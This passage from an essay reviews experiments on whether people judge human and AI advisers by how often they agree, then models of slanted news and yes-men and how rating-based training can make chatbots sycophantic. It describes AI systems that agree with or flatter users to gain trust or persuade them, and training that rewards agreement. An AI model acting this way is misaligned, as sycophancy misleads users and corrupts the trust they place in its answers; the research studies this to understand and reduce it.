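The scoring rule works only if her confidence is a good guide to when she is right. If she is 95% sure of an outdated rule on second knee scans, an AI that applies the new rule will score 0.05 each time, which is 0.45 below the neutral score of 0.5. An AI that disagrees with a claim she is 55% sure of scores only 0.05 below neutral. So her most confident mistakes do the most damage to the reputation of an AI that gets those claims right.

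### Telling good advisers from bad

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea by showing people two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and asking which contained more. Participants answered on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right", heard the opinion of one of four advisers, each represented by a photograph and a recorded voice, and then answered again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60%. One adviser in each pair was also calibrated, meaning that she was always right when she said she was sure.

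In the experiment, 46 participants each did 500 trials. Half heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half went straight to the next trial. Every so often, participants rated each adviser's accuracy, confidence, trustworthiness and influence. Pescetelli and Yeung combined these ratings into a competence score, and also measured influence directly by how far an adviser's opinion shifted a participant's confidence.

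Across both groups, the 46 participants rated the accurate and calibrated advisers as more competent and followed them more. Pescetelli and Yeung found no sign that feedback changed this, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In the group without feedback, the differences in how much participants followed the advisers were statistically reliable, but the differences in ratings were not quite. Rating differences that large would come up by chance about 7% of the time for accuracy and 5% for calibration.

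The participants without feedback also had an advantage that most users of AI lack, because everyone saw at the end of each block of trials what percentage of their final answers had been right. They couldn't tell from this which adviser was best, since all four appeared equally often, but it gave them a good idea of their own accuracy. As the agreement formula shows, a person needs to know their own accuracy to work out an adviser's accuracy from how often the two agree.

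### When agreement and accuracy come apart

The advisers in that experiment judged independently, so the accurate ones also agreed with participants more often. To find out whether people were responding to accuracy or agreement, Pescetelli and Yeung ran a second experiment with 46 people. The computer checked whether the participant's first answer was right, then set whether an adviser would agree, so the researchers could vary accuracy and agreement separately.

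| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 93% | 50% |
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 79% | 17% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 79% | 83% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 64% | 50% |

The adviser who was right 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time behaved like someone who shares the participant's mistakes, or like a sycophantic AI.

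Without feedback, participants rated advisers who agreed with them more often as more competent, and their ratings did not detectably differ between advisers who were 80% accurate and those who were 60% accurate. With feedback, accuracy had the largest effect on ratings, but participants still gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, even though the feedback gave them evidence that some of these advisers were no more accurate than the others. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people may value agreement for its own sake.

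Influence followed a slightly different pattern. Without feedback, people changed their answers and confidence more for advisers who often agreed with them, and somewhat more for accurate ones. The agreement-in-confidence rule can explain the effect of accuracy. If two advisers agree equally often, the more accurate one agrees more on the questions the participant got right, and people tend to be surer of those. When Pescetelli and Yeung applied the rule to participants' actual answers and confidence, it gave accurate advisers higher estimates, whereas counting agreements gave accurate and inaccurate advisers nearly the same estimates. But the effect of accuracy on influence without feedback was borderline (a difference that large would come up by chance about 5% of the time), and with 23 participants it may not be real.

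It's unclear why the participants' ratings didn't show it too. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people asked to rate an adviser fall back on what they noticed most, which was how often the adviser agreed with them.

Advisers who often agreed with participants also influenced them more on the trials where they disagreed. So participants had formed an opinion of each adviser and applied it to later advice, rather than only discounting each disagreement as it came. If this carries over to AI, a claims reviewer whose AI has agreed with her for a month may be more willing to follow it when it first contradicts her, even if it agreed only because it was copying her decisions.

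### Does confidence matter?

The second experiment couldn't show clearly whether people weight agreement by confidence, so Pescetelli and Yeung designed a third to test this directly. They analysed data from 48 people, who were given three advisers. The advisers were all right 70% of the time and agreed with participants about 58% of the time, and differed only in when they agreed.

| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right and sure | Agrees when the participant is right but unsure |
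|---|---|---|
| Bias-sharing | 80% | 60% |
| Unbiased | 70% | 70% |
| Anti-bias | 60% | 80% |

Someone who counted agreements would rate these advisers equally, but someone using the agreement-in-confidence rule would rate the bias-sharing adviser highest and the anti-bias adviser lowest.

Without feedback, participants rated the bias-sharing adviser highest and followed her most. With feedback, the order reversed, and they rated the anti-bias adviser highest. The anti-bias adviser's advice was slightly more useful, because hearing that you are right helps more when you are in doubt.

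The results fit the rule only loosely. The 23 participants without feedback rated the anti-bias adviser slightly above the unbiased one, though that difference could easily have been due to chance. Their ratings differed reliably only between the bias-sharing and unbiased advisers. When Pescetelli and Yeung applied the rule to the participants' data, it put the anti-bias adviser clearly below the other two but didn't reliably separate the bias-sharing and unbiased advisers. Across all three experiments, however, the rule predicted participants' final confidence a little better than counting did.

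Jaquiery, whose thesis came out of the same Oxford laboratory, tried to repeat the result in *Psychology of advisor choice*. In a laboratory study, 24 people chose between a bias-sharing and an anti-bias adviser on some trials. They picked the bias-sharing one 55% of the time, which could easily be chance, and the two advisers had almost the same influence. Jaquiery then ran an online study with 50 people and more extreme advisers. The bias-sharing adviser now agreed with 90% of the right answers that participants were sure of and 50% of those they were unsure of. People chose the bias-sharing adviser 47% of the time, and nearly everyone with a strong preference favored the anti-bias adviser.

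Jaquiery thinks confidence might still have an effect too small for these studies to detect. But so far there is much better evidence that people judge advisers by agreement than that they weight each agreement by how sure they were of their own answer.

### Choosing whom to ask

People who use several chatbots also decide which one to ask. Jaquiery studied this choice by having participants get to know two advisers separately. For each new question after that, participants gave a first answer and then chose which adviser to consult. Some participants compared dots, and others dated historical events, either by saying whether an event happened before or after a given year or by placing it on a timeline. While getting to know the advisers, about half of those who dated events received feedback, and none of those who compared dots did. The table shows how often people chose the adviser named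 first.

| Choice of advisers | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| Agrees more or agrees less | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| More accurate or agrees more | 54% | 49% | 81% |

If people had no preference, each figure would be around 50%. The 45%, 52%, 54% and 49% are not reliably different from that.

The top row suggests that people can sometimes find a better adviser without feedback, but not on the harder task. Jaquiery thinks the difficulty of the dates probably explains this, and the agreement formula supports that explanation. People judging dates alone were right only about 60% of the time, so they would have agreed with an independent adviser who was right 80% of the time only about four percentage points more often than with one who was right 59% of the time. They saw each adviser's answers to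 14 questions, so the difference would have been less than one extra agreement.

In Jaquiery's experiments, people without feedback preferred the adviser who agreed with them more often. In the dots task, the two advisers were equally accurate, so this preference didn't lead to worse advice. In the dates task, the agreeing adviser was slightly less accurate (about 67% against 72%). The preference for agreement disappeared when people had feedback. But Jaquiery couldn't show that the preferences of people with and without feedback reliably differed, so feedback may have made less difference than this suggests.

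In the dots task, one adviser was right 80% of the time and agreed with participants 63% of the time, while the other was right 63% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. On average, participants didn't prefer the adviser who agreed more often, as they would have if they judged advisers only by agreement. About half had a clear preference, but they were split almost evenly between the two advisers. The choice mattered because only the accurate adviser raised participants' accuracy, by about 5 points.

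One explanation is that people don't always want to hear from the adviser they trust most. Jaquiery points out that an adviser who often disagrees is harder to predict and may be more interesting, and that people who suspect they are wrong learn more from someone who doesn't just repeat their answer. So some people may have thought the agreeing adviser was better and still asked the other one. Similarly, a reviewer might trust the chatbot that usually agrees with her but ask another when she wants her judgment challenged.

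None of these preferences is very strong. In the dots study that compared accurate and inaccurate advisers, people chose the adviser at the top of the screen 65% of the time, and position affected their choices more than accuracy did. Jaquiery balanced the positions in that study but later found that each adviser had always stayed in the same place in the dates studies, so some of the percentages from the dates studies may partly reflect position. The samples were also small, and the 49% in the bottom row comes from 14 people.

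The tasks are also artificial. Few people have a strong opinion about which box has more dots, or mind much if an adviser contradicts them about it. People probably care more about agreement when their professional judgment or their politics is at stake, so these experiments may understate how much agreement matters. But the dots and dates studies also deliberately removed the reasons, reputations and qualifications that real advisers come with, and people who have that information may rely on agreement less.

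### First impressions

In Jaquiery's laboratory study, people whose adviser agreed with them more in the first block of trials tended to choose that adviser more in later blocks. Jaquiery ran this analysis only after the main one had given a weak result, so the pattern is still a hypothesis to test. A study of financial advice also suggests that people favor advisers who agree with them.

In *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) had people choose between online advisers' recommendations on a series of financial topics. In some versions, one adviser gave bad advice on the first two topics and good advice on the last two, while a rival did the reverse. People more often followed the advisers who gave good advice first. Their opinions of the advisers also depended on the difficulty and order of the topics, so an adviser could manipulate those opinions with what Agnew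 and colleagues call a confirmation strategy.

Advisers who begin with easy topics probably earn trust because clients can recognise good advice there, where it matches what they already know. Clients then keep trusting the adviser on harder topics, where they can't tell good advice from bad. They are right to agree with the early advice, but its quality is weak evidence of how well the adviser handles hard questions.

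The agreement-in-confidence rule predicts part of this. When a client hears an adviser's third recommendation, her opinion of the adviser rests on the first two, so good early advice makes her more likely to follow bad advice later. But the rule takes an average, which doesn't depend on order, so two advisers who gave the same advice in opposite orders should end with equal reputations.

*Learning and Confirmation Bias*, a follow-up by the same researchers, suggests why the first impression can last longer than that. In its model, clients interpret unclear advice as confirming the opinion they already have of the adviser. The paper reports that almost two thirds of participants made choices consistent with a limited-memory model of this kind. Suppose an AI has agreed with the reviewer on twenty easy claims and then gives a verdict on a claim she has no idea about. According to the rule, she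 should score it 0.5, which is no evidence either way. If she instead assumes the AI is right because it has been right before, and counts this as another success, her trust rises although she has learned nothing new. This is a version of the double counting that Hsiaw and Cheng describe, but in the adviser's favour.

Agnew and colleagues also found that people based their choices on advisers' professional credentials and their own past experience, as well as on agreement. The study is closer to real life than the dots experiments because it concerned decisions that many people have to make. But each adviser gave participants only a few recommendations, and someone who uses a chatbot daily has many more chances to revise a first impression.

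### What the rule would do in a group

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated what would happen if everyone in a group judged everyone else this way. The simulated agents repeatedly had to decide whether something belonged to category A or category B, using unclear evidence. They formed two equally accurate groups, one leaning towards A and the other towards B. After each decision, an agent heard another agent's answer and adjusted its trust in that agent, using feedback if there was any and the agreement-in-confidence rule if there wasn't.

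Without feedback, agents came to trust those who shared their leaning more than those who didn't, although neither group was more accurate. This happened less when feedback was common or the evidence was clear. It also happened less when the agents' perception was noisier, because random errors made their decisions depend less on their leanings.

In some simulations, Pescetelli and Yeung let the agents revise their biases from the halfway point as they learned from one another. When agents met partners at random, both groups soon lost their bias, even without feedback. When agents sought out the partners they trusted most and feedback was rare, the bias lasted. Agents biased towards A mostly asked others biased towards A, so they heard A more often than they should have and took this as evidence that A was common.

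Pescetelli and Yeung set the rules the agents followed, so these results show what would happen if people behaved like this, not that they do. Jaquiery's participants seem to have behaved only partly like this. Without feedback, they chose the adviser who agreed with them more only about 60% of the time, and they showed no overall preference for that adviser when the other was more accurate. People who sometimes ask an adviser who disagrees with them would be partly protected from this effect, as the agents with random partners were.

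## Do people judge AI systems by agreement?

Pescetelli and Yeung's advisers had faces and recorded voices, and people may judge software differently, for instance because they assume it is accurate before seeing any of its answers. Lu and Yin wrote in 2021 that no one had systematically studied whether people judge machine-learning models by agreement, and ran three experiments to find out. Their models were much simpler than today's chatbots, giving only yes-or-no predictions without reasons.

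### Three models with equal accuracy

Lu and Yin asked people to predict whether one speed-dater wanted to see another again. They used a pilot study with 315 people to pick 20 questions that people felt sure about and usually answered the same way. The majority's answer was right on 14 of these. Lu and Yin then made up the predictions of three models, which were each right on 14 questions but agreed with the majority to different degrees.

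| Agreement with the majority | Agreed where the majority was right | Agreed where the majority was wrong | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 of 14 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| 70% | 11 of 14 | 3 of 6 | 14 of 20 |
| 40% | 8 of 14 | 0 of 6 | 14 of 20 |

Each of the 301 participants worked through the 20 questions with one of these models, without being told which answers were correct. Not everyone gave the majority's answer, so the models matched participants' initial judgments 90%, 67% and 45% of the time. Participants then answered ten more questions, which Lu and Yin had chosen because people felt unsure about them. All three models made the same predictions on these questions, and seven of the ten were right. Any difference in how much people relied on the models therefore had to come from the first 20 questions.

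When a model had agreed with people more often, they thought it was more accurate, competent and reliable, and they trusted and followed it more. The switch fractions of the 100% and 40% groups differed by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), so a random person from the 100% group would have a higher switch fraction than a random person from the 40% group about 64% of the time. Reliance rose with agreement whether the model was right or wrong.

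A participant who knew her own accuracy could have recognized 90% agreement as a sign that the model shared her mistakes. People in this experiment were probably right on about two-thirds of the first 20 questions, and an independent AI can't agree with someone more often than she is right.

Agreement from the model people trusted least was the most useful confirmation that an answer was right. When the 40% model agreed with the majority, both were always right, whereas the 100% model and the majority were both right only 70% of the time.

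The extra trust may have made people more accurate, since the model was right on seven of the ten later questions and people were unsure of their own answers. But they had no good reason to follow it more than the other groups did, and they would probably have trusted a worse model just as much if it had agreed with them as often.

### When people learn how accurate the AI was

In another experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin used models that were right on either 50% or 80% of the first 20 questions and agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80%, which made four groups. After these questions, they told participants the model's overall accuracy but not which of its answers had been right.

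Participants then relied more on the accurate model than on the inaccurate one (d = 0.32 for the switch fraction), and agreement had no consistent effect. Among participants whose model had been 80% accurate, those it had often agreed with seemed to rely on it slightly less, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Lu and Yin suggest an explanation for this reversal. If a model often contradicts someone and she then learns that it was very accurate, she may suspect that she is bad at the task. The agreement formula supports this reasoning. If she knows that the AI is right 80% of the time and assumes that their judgments are independent, she can use the formula to calculate her own accuracy. She would conclude from 50% agreement that she was only guessing and should follow the AI, and from 80% agreement that she was never wrong and should ignore it. Both conclusions were false,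 because everyone answered the same questions and the majority was right on 70% of them.

Agreement still affected trust in the model among people who learned that it had been 80% accurate. They rated it as more competent and reliable if it had agreed with them more often, even though agreement didn't seem to affect how much they relied on it. Among people who learned that it had been 50% accurate, agreement made no difference to the ratings.

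This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks that an accuracy figure stops people from relying on agreement. It had no comparison group without the figure, and its two agreement levels were only 30 points apart. In the experiment with 301 people, reliance differed reliably only between groups whose agreement levels were 60 points apart, so a 30-point gap might have had little effect even if people had learned nothing about accuracy.

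Feedback on each question, rather than a single figure, doesn't always lead people to use an AI better. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, gave 1,511 people a similar speed-dating task with an AI that was better at it than people were. Outcome feedback after each prediction raised the weight people gave the AI's advice more reliably than explanations did, but participants became only slightly more accurate. Some went past the AI's estimate, and others moved away from it. People who followed the AI and then learned that their own first answer had been closer to the truth trusted the AI much less on later questions and often went against its advice.

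### Whether confidence matters

Lu and Yin also tested whether agreement counts for more when people are sure of their answers. In their third experiment, with 402 people and no feedback, every model agreed with the majority on eight of the first 12 questions. The groups differed in whether six of those agreements, and the four disagreements, fell on questions people felt sure or unsure about. Under the agreement-in-confidence rule, people should rely most on a model that agrees with them when they are sure and disagrees when they are unsure.

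The results only partly fit the rule. When the model had agreed with people on questions they felt sure about, they relied on it less if its disagreements had also been on sure questions rather than unsure ones (d = 0.27). When it had agreed with them on questions they felt unsure about, the type of question it disagreed on made no difference.

Lu and Yin found a possible reason in how participants rated their own accuracy. People whose agreements with the model came on questions they felt unsure about rated the model as less accurate, but they also rated their own answers as less accurate. Reliance may depend on how much better people think the AI is than they are, and the rule leaves this out because it estimates only the AI's accuracy.

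This experiment is also weaker evidence because, contrary to plan, the models agreed with some groups more often than others. Lu and Yin therefore analysed only the 308 people whose model had agreed with them on at most eight questions. This selection depended on how people had answered, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. Like Jaquiery's failed attempts to repeat the effect of confidence, the experiment leaves it unclear how much people's confidence affects the weight they give to agreement.

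If the pattern is real, it could be a problem for people who feel they don't know enough about a subject. Someone who mostly agrees with an AI on questions she is unsure about may not react when it contradicts her on something she knows well.

### An experiment where agreement barely mattered

Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, found much less. They showed 493 people descriptions of criminal defendants from Pennsylvania and asked them to predict whether police would arrest each one again within three years. After each answer, participants saw an AI's prediction and its estimated probability, and could revise their answer.

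Fogliato and colleagues built two real models that were each right about 66% of the time. Ten of the first 15 cases were defendants on whom the models disagreed. For each of these ten, a program used the participant's answer to choose which model's prediction to show her, so that the AI agreed with one group on nine of the ten cases, another on five and another on one. This design let Fogliato and colleagues truthfully tell everyone that the predictions came from a well-calibrated model, meaning that when it gives defendants a 70% chance of re-arrest, about 70% of them are arrested again.

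Participants then judged 15 more cases with the help of one of the models. The share of final answers that matched the AI's was almost the same whether it had agreed with them on nine, five or one of the hard cases. The switch fraction was 9 percentage points higher when the AI had agreed on five cases than when it had agreed on one, but only among participants who hadn't received outcome feedback, and the difference was borderline. It was clearer in the hard cases alone. Agreement on nine cases didn't raise reliance further. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may have seen an AI that nearly always agreed with them as redundant, and one that rarely agreed as full of mistakes.

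The experiment had about 80 people for each combination of agreement and feedback, so it would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Lu and Yin found between their extreme groups, but it could have missed a smaller one.

### Why the two experiments may differ

Lu and Yin varied how often the AI agreed with people on questions they felt sure about, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on hard cases, where the agreement-in-confidence rule gives agreement less weight. All the groups in the Fogliato study also saw the AI's predictions for five easy cases. The AI usually agreed with them on these, so each group had similar evidence from the cases where agreement should count most.

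Participants also had good reason to ignore whether the AI agreed with them on the hard cases. They got only about 45% of those cases right, so agreement was almost no evidence of the AI's quality.

Another difference is that participants already knew something about the AI. They had read that it was well calibrated, with an explanation of what this meant, and they saw a probability with each prediction. In the Lu and Yin experiment where agreement mattered most, participants could judge the model only by agreement. When Lu and Yin revealed a model's overall accuracy, agreement stopped having a clear effect on reliance in their study too. So people may rely on agreement only when they lack better information about an AI's accuracy.

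This explanation seems the most plausible, but comparing the two experiments can't confirm it because they differ in several ways at once. Fogliato and colleagues suggest others. People may not be as drawn to a like-minded program as to a like-minded person, or they may need to have something deeper in common with it than a few answers, such as sharing values with the people who built it.

Fogliato and colleagues found that agreement raised participants' ratings of their own predictive ability when they received no feedback, but found no such effect when they did. Without feedback, people whose AI had agreed with them on five hard cases rated themselves 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than people whose AI had agreed with them on one. Agreement on nine cases added another 0.17 points, although this increase was borderline.

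If participants believed that the AI was good, they could reasonably treat its agreement as evidence of their own accuracy. Lu and Yin's participants may likewise have used agreement to judge their own accuracy after learning their model's accuracy. But in Fogliato and colleagues' study the program had arranged the matches, so participants had learned nothing about their ability. Greater confidence could also make them discount the AI more the next time it disagrees, though Fogliato and colleagues didn't test this.

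Outcome feedback lowered reliance on the AI in this experiment but raised it in Ahn and colleagues' experiment. The selection of cases probably explains the difference. On each hard case, exactly one of the two models was right. Participants were right on about 45% of these cases, so the AI they saw was right on about 46% if it agreed with them nine times out of ten and about 54% if it agreed one time out of ten. People who got feedback therefore saw the AI fail on about half of the hard cases.

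### Conversations with a chatbot

Chatbots can argue for their answers, which gives people more evidence about whether the answers are good but also more ways to be misled. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot's record is very good or very bad. Students first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

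On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's first answer, and Jones and colleagues recorded how often she adopted its answer. The table gives the conversation results from three experiments. In the first two, the fifth question was the one the student had answered with the least confidence, and in the third it was the one she had answered correctly with the most confidence.

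| Experiment | Outcome feedback | AI always right before | AI right half the time before | AI never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 people) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 people) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an AI that had always been wrong than on one that had always been right. Without feedback, they relied on both about equally, and the 10-point difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback mattered, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to the feedback and no-feedback groups. The result was similar when the AI sent only a one-line message naming an answer. With feedback, 25% of people followed the message if the AI had always been right, and 6% did if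 it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The design kept students from learning anything about the AI from its agreement with them, so these results don't show that people don't judge AI by agreement, or that agreement is uninformative in practice. In every group, the AI agreed with the student on two of the first four questions. The students were very sure of all four answers but were right on only two. An AI that was always right agreed with a student on the two she got right, and an AI that was never right agreed on the two she got wrong.

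Someone who counted agreements would have rated both AIs at 50%. The agreement-in-confidence rule gives the same result. If she was 95% sure of each answer, each AI would score 0.95 twice and 0.05 twice, for an average of 0.5.

The experiments are consistent with people judging AIs by agreement, but they didn't test this interpretation. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the balanced design may have stopped people from learning through agreement. To find out, they would have to let the rate of agreement differ between groups, as it usually would outside a laboratory.

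### Noticing errors without losing trust

The students without feedback could also judge the AI by the quality of its arguments. In the second experiment, when the AI disagreed with a student on one of the first four questions, she adopted its answer 83% of the time if the AI was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. So students often resisted false arguments on questions they felt sure about. In an exit survey, they also rated how often the AI had been wrong, giving the always-right AI 3.0 out of 7 and the never-right AI 4.0.

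Yet this didn't make them less willing to follow the bad AI on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable. If so, people don't always trust an AI less after a disagreement, even when they think it was wrong. Alternatively, the two times it agreed with them may have made up for the two times it didn't, as the agreement-in-confidence rule would predict.

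People also trusted the AI from the start. In a fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback. When the AI disagreed with participants on the first question, before they had any evidence of its quality, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. When people already follow an AI's advice this often, its agreement with them can't increase their reliance much, so agreement may matter mainly by keeping them from losing trust.

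By the last question, participants followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which didn't reliably differ. So a confirmed record of good answers seems to have increased an AI's influence more than a person's. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect an AI to behave more consistently, or that human advisers explained even correct answers badly.

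An AI can also flatter people while disagreeing with them. Across the four experiments, chatbots that flattered people were more persuasive, even after Jones and colleagues controlled for how sure the person was and whether the AI was right. When they looked only at a chatbot's first message, flattery was the only tactic that predicted whether it would persuade the person. This is only a correlation, since they didn't assign flattery at random. If flattery does make chatbots more persuasive, a sycophantic AI could win people over when it contradicts them as well as when it agrees.

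These conversations were also unusual. The AI argued for an answer the researchers had chosen, students earned nothing for being right, and five short chats are very different from months of using an assistant. As in the dots experiments, the questions had clear answers that few people care much about.

### Professionals

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or paid online workers, and Lu and Yin warn against assuming that experts would behave the same way. Experts usually have better grounds for judging an AI by agreement, because they are right more often.

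Some evidence suggests that experts do judge AI systems by agreement. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) studied mental health triage, which means deciding what kind of help a patient needs and how urgently. They gave psychologists written cases along with recommendations from a mock AI system. The psychologists trusted the AI more, and accepted its recommendations more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgments.

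This doesn't show how much psychologists rely on the AI, since they had no need to change their minds when it agreed with them. Their increased trust is more informative, because it may carry over to later cases. Trusting the AI more isn't necessarily a mistake, because if the psychologists were usually right, a match was some evidence that the AI was good.

Judging an AI by agreement is most dangerous when the person and the AI are both wrong. Rosenbacke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on doctors' use of AI, distinguishes three kinds of error. In a "true conflict" error, a clinician is wrong and ignores the AI's correct advice. In a "false conflict" error, she is right, but the AI persuades her to adopt a wrong diagnosis. In a "false confirmation" error, the AI supports a diagnosis that was already wrong. A clinician who accepts the AI's advice only when it matches her own view avoids false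 conflict errors but makes a true conflict error whenever she is wrong and the AI is right.

Guidance from Health Education England, the former training body for England's health service, warns clinicians against accepting an AI's output uncritically when it agrees with their intuition (confirmation bias) and rejecting it without proper thought when it doesn't (rejection bias). The guidance also notes that agreement can be falsely reassuring if the AI is working on a kind of case it can't handle well, and that clinicians are least likely to check an answer that looks right to them.

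People can also favor a prediction because it agrees with a stereotype. In an experiment on teachers' performance, people saw a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

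A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants didn't find this pattern. It ran shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to this kind of bias. Professionals may be able to resist the bias if they have a recent reason to watch for it, but the experiment can't show whether the scandal was the cause.

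### How people overrule an AI

Most of these experiments recorded people's answers but not their reasons. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people, most of them frequent users of AI tools, to think aloud while making predictions with an AI's help. They found three reasons why people overruled it. Some had a strong feeling that a different answer was right. Others thought, after reading the AI's explanation, that it had relied on something irrelevant or misjudged how important something was. Others knew of a general weakness in AI systems that made a mistake likely in that case.

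Someone who overrules the AI only because her own answer feels right violates Christensen's Independence principle. A flaw she notices in the AI's reasoning, or a weakness she knows it has, can be independent evidence against it, because she can recognize either without having an answer of her own. But she may misjudge what is relevant, and explanations can make such checking harder. When Chen and colleagues showed people how much each fact had contributed to the AI's prediction, people agreed with wrong predictions more often than they would have working alone.

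People did better when they instead saw two similar past cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each. They followed the AI less when it was wrong, and on average they were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. This evidence is tentative because the study had only 26 participants. The true answers showed people whether the AI had been right in those two cases, so they could judge it partly by that and not only by whether it agreed with them.

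## How users' liking for agreement shapes AI systems

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers decided how the AI would answer and then watched how people judged it. Outside the laboratory, people's judgments also change the AI, because developers adjust their systems in response to users. If users reward agreement, because they mistake it for competence or enjoy it, developers will tend to produce systems that agree with them. Economists described the same incentive for newspapers and employees long before chatbots existed.

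### Newspapers that report what readers expect

Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) models news firms that try to build a reputation for quality by slanting their reports towards what readers already believe. This can happen even when readers are perfectly rational, as long as they are unsure how good the newspaper is.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that the mayor took a bribe. She thinks her newspaper is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or ordinary (right 80% of the time). Imagine 1,000 such stories, half from each kind of newspaper, in which 70% of the accused are guilty.

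| | Excellent newspapers | Ordinary newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Report that the accused is guilty | 350 | 310 |
| Report that the accused is innocent | 150 | 190 |

The incentive to slant arises in three steps.

1. Ordinary newspapers make mistakes, and more of these mistakes clear the guilty than accuse the innocent, because more of the accused are guilty. So ordinary newspapers contradict the reader's expectation more often than excellent ones do.
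2. If the newspaper reports that the mayor is guilty, the reader should raise the chance that it is excellent from 50% to 53% (350 of 660). If it reports that he is innocent, she should lower that chance to 44% (150 of 340).
3. The editor of an ordinary newspaper can work this out too. When his reporters conclude that the mayor is innocent, they are right 63% of the time (120 of 190), but he protects his reputation better by printing that the mayor is guilty.

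If every ordinary editor did this on every such story and readers never suspected it, ordinary newspapers would be right 70% of the time instead of 80%, and readers would do just as well without them.

Readers who suspect slanting limit it, because if ordinary newspapers hardly ever clear anyone, a report of innocence becomes a sign of an excellent newspaper. In this example, slanting stops improving a newspaper's reputation once ordinary editors suppress about a fifth of their findings of innocence. Ordinary newspapers then report guilt as often as excellent ones do and are right about 78% of the time, and readers learn nothing about a newspaper's quality from its reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that this kind of bias can leave everyone in the market worse off.

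Their model predicts less bias when readers get independent evidence of the truth. If the truth about the mayor comes out, a wrong report proves that the newspaper isn't excellent. In the example, an ordinary editor does better by reporting honestly if the truth comes out on more than about 38% of stories. Many AI users find out the truth far less often. Chatbots can also slant their answers more precisely than newspapers can, because users often state their opinions in their questions, while an editor has to guess what thousands of readers expect.

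### Employees who report what the boss thinks

Prendergast (1993) found a similar incentive in firms that pay workers according to a supervisor's subjective evaluation, in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model.

1. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a machine. She already has a rough estimate.
2. An employee can get a more accurate estimate, but only by working hard at it.
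3. Nobody will ever learn the true number, so the boss can judge his estimate only against hers. She pays him more the closer the two are.
4. The employee then has a reason to find out what she thinks, and to spend less effort on the machine.

The payment scheme works as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's estimate. Her estimate is the true number plus an error he can't predict, so his best guess at her number is also his best guess at the true one, and he earns the most by working hard and reporting honestly. Once he learns something about her error, the two guesses differ. If his work points to a setting of 1,400 but he has heard her say it should be about 1,000, he earns the most by reporting 1,000.

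Overcoming Bias objects that the model doesn't fit real yes-men very well. A boss who understood the problem would hide her opinion until the last moment, but bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. They may want to show that they are in charge, or their own superiors may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Chatbot users also reveal their opinions, but often simply because it is hard to ask for advice about a quarrel without giving their own side.

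Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disagreed, arguing that a well-designed contract can get workers both to make an effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, yes-men result from badly designed rewards, and a firm can avoid them. AI developers can similarly give users' ratings less influence over training, or try to design a reward that agreement alone can't earn.

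### From a rating to a chatbot's behaviour

Developers can unintentionally make a chatbot sycophantic by training it on people's ratings. This training usually has three stages.

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the one she prefers. Developers call a large collection of such choices preference data. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users provide similar information.
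2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives any answer a score for how much people would probably like it.
3. The chatbot writes many more answers and the reward model scores them. The developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning.

People's preferences are only part of the reward used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several criteria, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

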